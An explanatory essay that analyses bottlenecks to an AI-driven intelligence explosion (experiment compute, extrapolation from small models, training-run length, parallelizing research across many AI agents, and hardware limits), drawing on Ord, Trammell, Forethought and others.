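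Research judgement can increase the number of successful experiments a fixed amount of compute allows, but the gain is limited. Suppose one experiment in ten succeeds and all of them take the same compute. Researchers who can recognise and stop a failure a tenth of the way through use 1.9 experiments' worth of compute for each success instead of 10, so they get about 5.3 times as many successes from the same chips. Perfect foresight would raise this only to ten times, because the successful experiments still have to run. To gain more than that, researchers would need more valuable ideas or smaller experiments.

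Researchers can make experiments smaller if they learn to extrapolate, which means training several small models and using the trend to predict how a large one would perform. Whitfill and Wu represent this ability with a number, x. If experiments a thousandth the size of the largest training run are as informative as full-sized ones, x is 1,000 and the company can run 1,000 times as many.

If AI can extrapolate from experiments to models a fixed number of times larger, research speeds up, but this doesn't change whether it keeps accelerating. To change that, the ratio has to rise as AI improves. If each generation of models had ten times the effective compute of the last, and AI could also extrapolate ten times further with each generation, the experiments could stay the same size.

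Chan, Winter and colleagues note that researchers can already make some predictions about large models from very small ones, and could plausibly learn to make better predictions. But small tests can mislead, because techniques like reinforcement learning from human feedback may not help small models at all. Nobody knows how much better researchers can get at extrapolating, and this may be the most important ability if useful experiments otherwise have to grow with the largest models.

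### Months between generations

Even with enough chips, each round of improvement takes time. Ord calls the time for one round of the feedback loop the generation time. It can be seconds when an AI system rewrites the software tools around a model, months when it improves the main stage of training, and decades when it develops a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology. The fastest loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research. An agent that kept rewriting its own tools without changing the underlying model would probably soon run out of improvements.

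A three-month training run makes fast progress much harder. Software quality now doubles about 2.7 times a year, so ten times that pace would mean about 27 doublings a year. If new models arrived only every three months, each would need almost seven doublings, or a roughly 100-fold improvement, compared with a twofold improvement if they arrived every two weeks.

Even with delays, progress could accelerate enormously. Suppose a model with capability C is followed by one with capability C + C². Starting from 1, capability would rise to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806. With three months between models, this would take a year. Growth like this could compress years of progress into months, though it would never reach infinity.

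Chan, Winter and colleagues write that developers can get around long training runs by continuing to improve one model after its main training, or by making training more efficient. Forethought argues that algorithms have made both training runs and experiments more efficient, so an intelligence explosion could keep shortening them.

A company can use a gain in algorithmic efficiency to shorten training or to train a more capable model, but it can't use the full gain for both. If its algorithms become four times as efficient, it can train an equally capable model in about three weeks instead of three months, or use four times as much effective compute over the full three months. It could also split the gain and use twice as much effective compute over about six and a half weeks. If training runs are the bottleneck, shortening them this way leaves less of each gain for making the next model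 more capable.

Ord describes an explosion that begins with exponential progress at the speed of human research. The growth rate then rises as AI takes over the research and shortens each round of improvement. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, progress continues as a steady but much faster exponential, then levels off as improvements run out. He also points out that merely speeding up today's progress tenfold would bring a decade of progress each year, with many of the same dangers.

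### Dividing work among millions of researchers

Some problems have to be solved in sequence, because researchers can't choose the second experiment until they have seen the result of the first. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No matter how many of today's engineers join the project, they can't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, make them and test them, probably over several rounds.

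If a company has 20 million AI researchers but can find useful, separate work for only 100,000, the rest add nothing. Standard growth models ignore this, so Trammell adds another input, parallelization technology, which includes any tool that helps divide, coordinate and recombine research. One example would be a simulator that let engineers test many changes to the robot factory at once. Another is the system Anthropic built for running teams of agents.

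What happens after full automation depends on how quickly this technology improves:

- If it improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, an explosion can proceed as the standard models predict.
- If it improves more slowly than that but faster than AI technology itself, an explosion still happens, but takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may make progress faster without making it keep accelerating.

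Trammell thinks that technological progress has usually been limited more by the number of researchers than by the ability to coordinate them. Automation could reverse this by suddenly making researchers abundant. A Forethought author doubts that a similar limit would apply soon, because no field of science has reached the point where adding researchers is useless. But no field has had to absorb so many so quickly. Chan, Winter and colleagues note that the number of US researchers took seven decades to grow 100-fold, whereas an automated workforce might do so in months or years.

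AI systems have some advantages at coordination. Copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of education, and share code and experimental records immediately. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain. However, identical copies tend to have the same biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein working with one Niels Bohr. Developers could make additional copies more useful by training AI researchers to think more differently from one another.

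*AReaL-RSI* (2026) provides some early evidence that coordination helps. It tested teams of AI agents on tasks that included speeding up kernels, the small programs that do a chip's calculations. Agents that shared their experience and had specialised roles produced kernels that ran in 1.9–27.5% less time than those from agents working independently. They also did better than agents that shared experience without specialised roles. These gains are useful but modest, and the experiment is only weak evidence about coordinating millions of agents on research that takes months to test.

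Trammell proposes a more direct test, in which researchers would give increasingly large groups of agents a fixed period to speed up the training of NanoGPT, and find the point at which extra agents mostly duplicate each other's work. They could then measure how far better coordination tools move that point. The result would show whether skill at organising research can keep up with a growing workforce.

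### What needs new hardware

The updates in a training run must happen in order, however well researchers coordinate, because each update to the model's parameters starts from the result of the previous one. Extra chips can only let each update use more data. AI researchers might find training methods that need fewer updates or move data between chips more efficiently. Once those improvements are exhausted, the speed of the chips and their connections sets a minimum time for each update, which only faster hardware can reduce.

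A stock of chips can also do only a fixed number of calculations in a month. Forethought mentions that, in theory, infinitely many AI researchers could replace experiments by working through a neural network's calculations in their heads. That would not help a company with a fixed stock of chips, because its AI researchers run on those chips. If the experiments that matter must grow with the largest models, and AI cannot learn to extrapolate from smaller experiments, the company needs more hardware to keep accelerating.

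In practice, companies keep buying chips. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, though much of that compute will serve customers. In Forethought's formula, the ceiling rises in proportion to research compute, so tripling that compute would raise the ceiling from about 32 times today's pace to about 96 times.

New hardware might still come too late to prolong a burst of progress. In the earlier example, progress returned to today's pace after little more than four months, but AI companies wait many months for a new chip design to go into production. During the burst, they would have to rely mostly on chips they already had or had ordered before it began.
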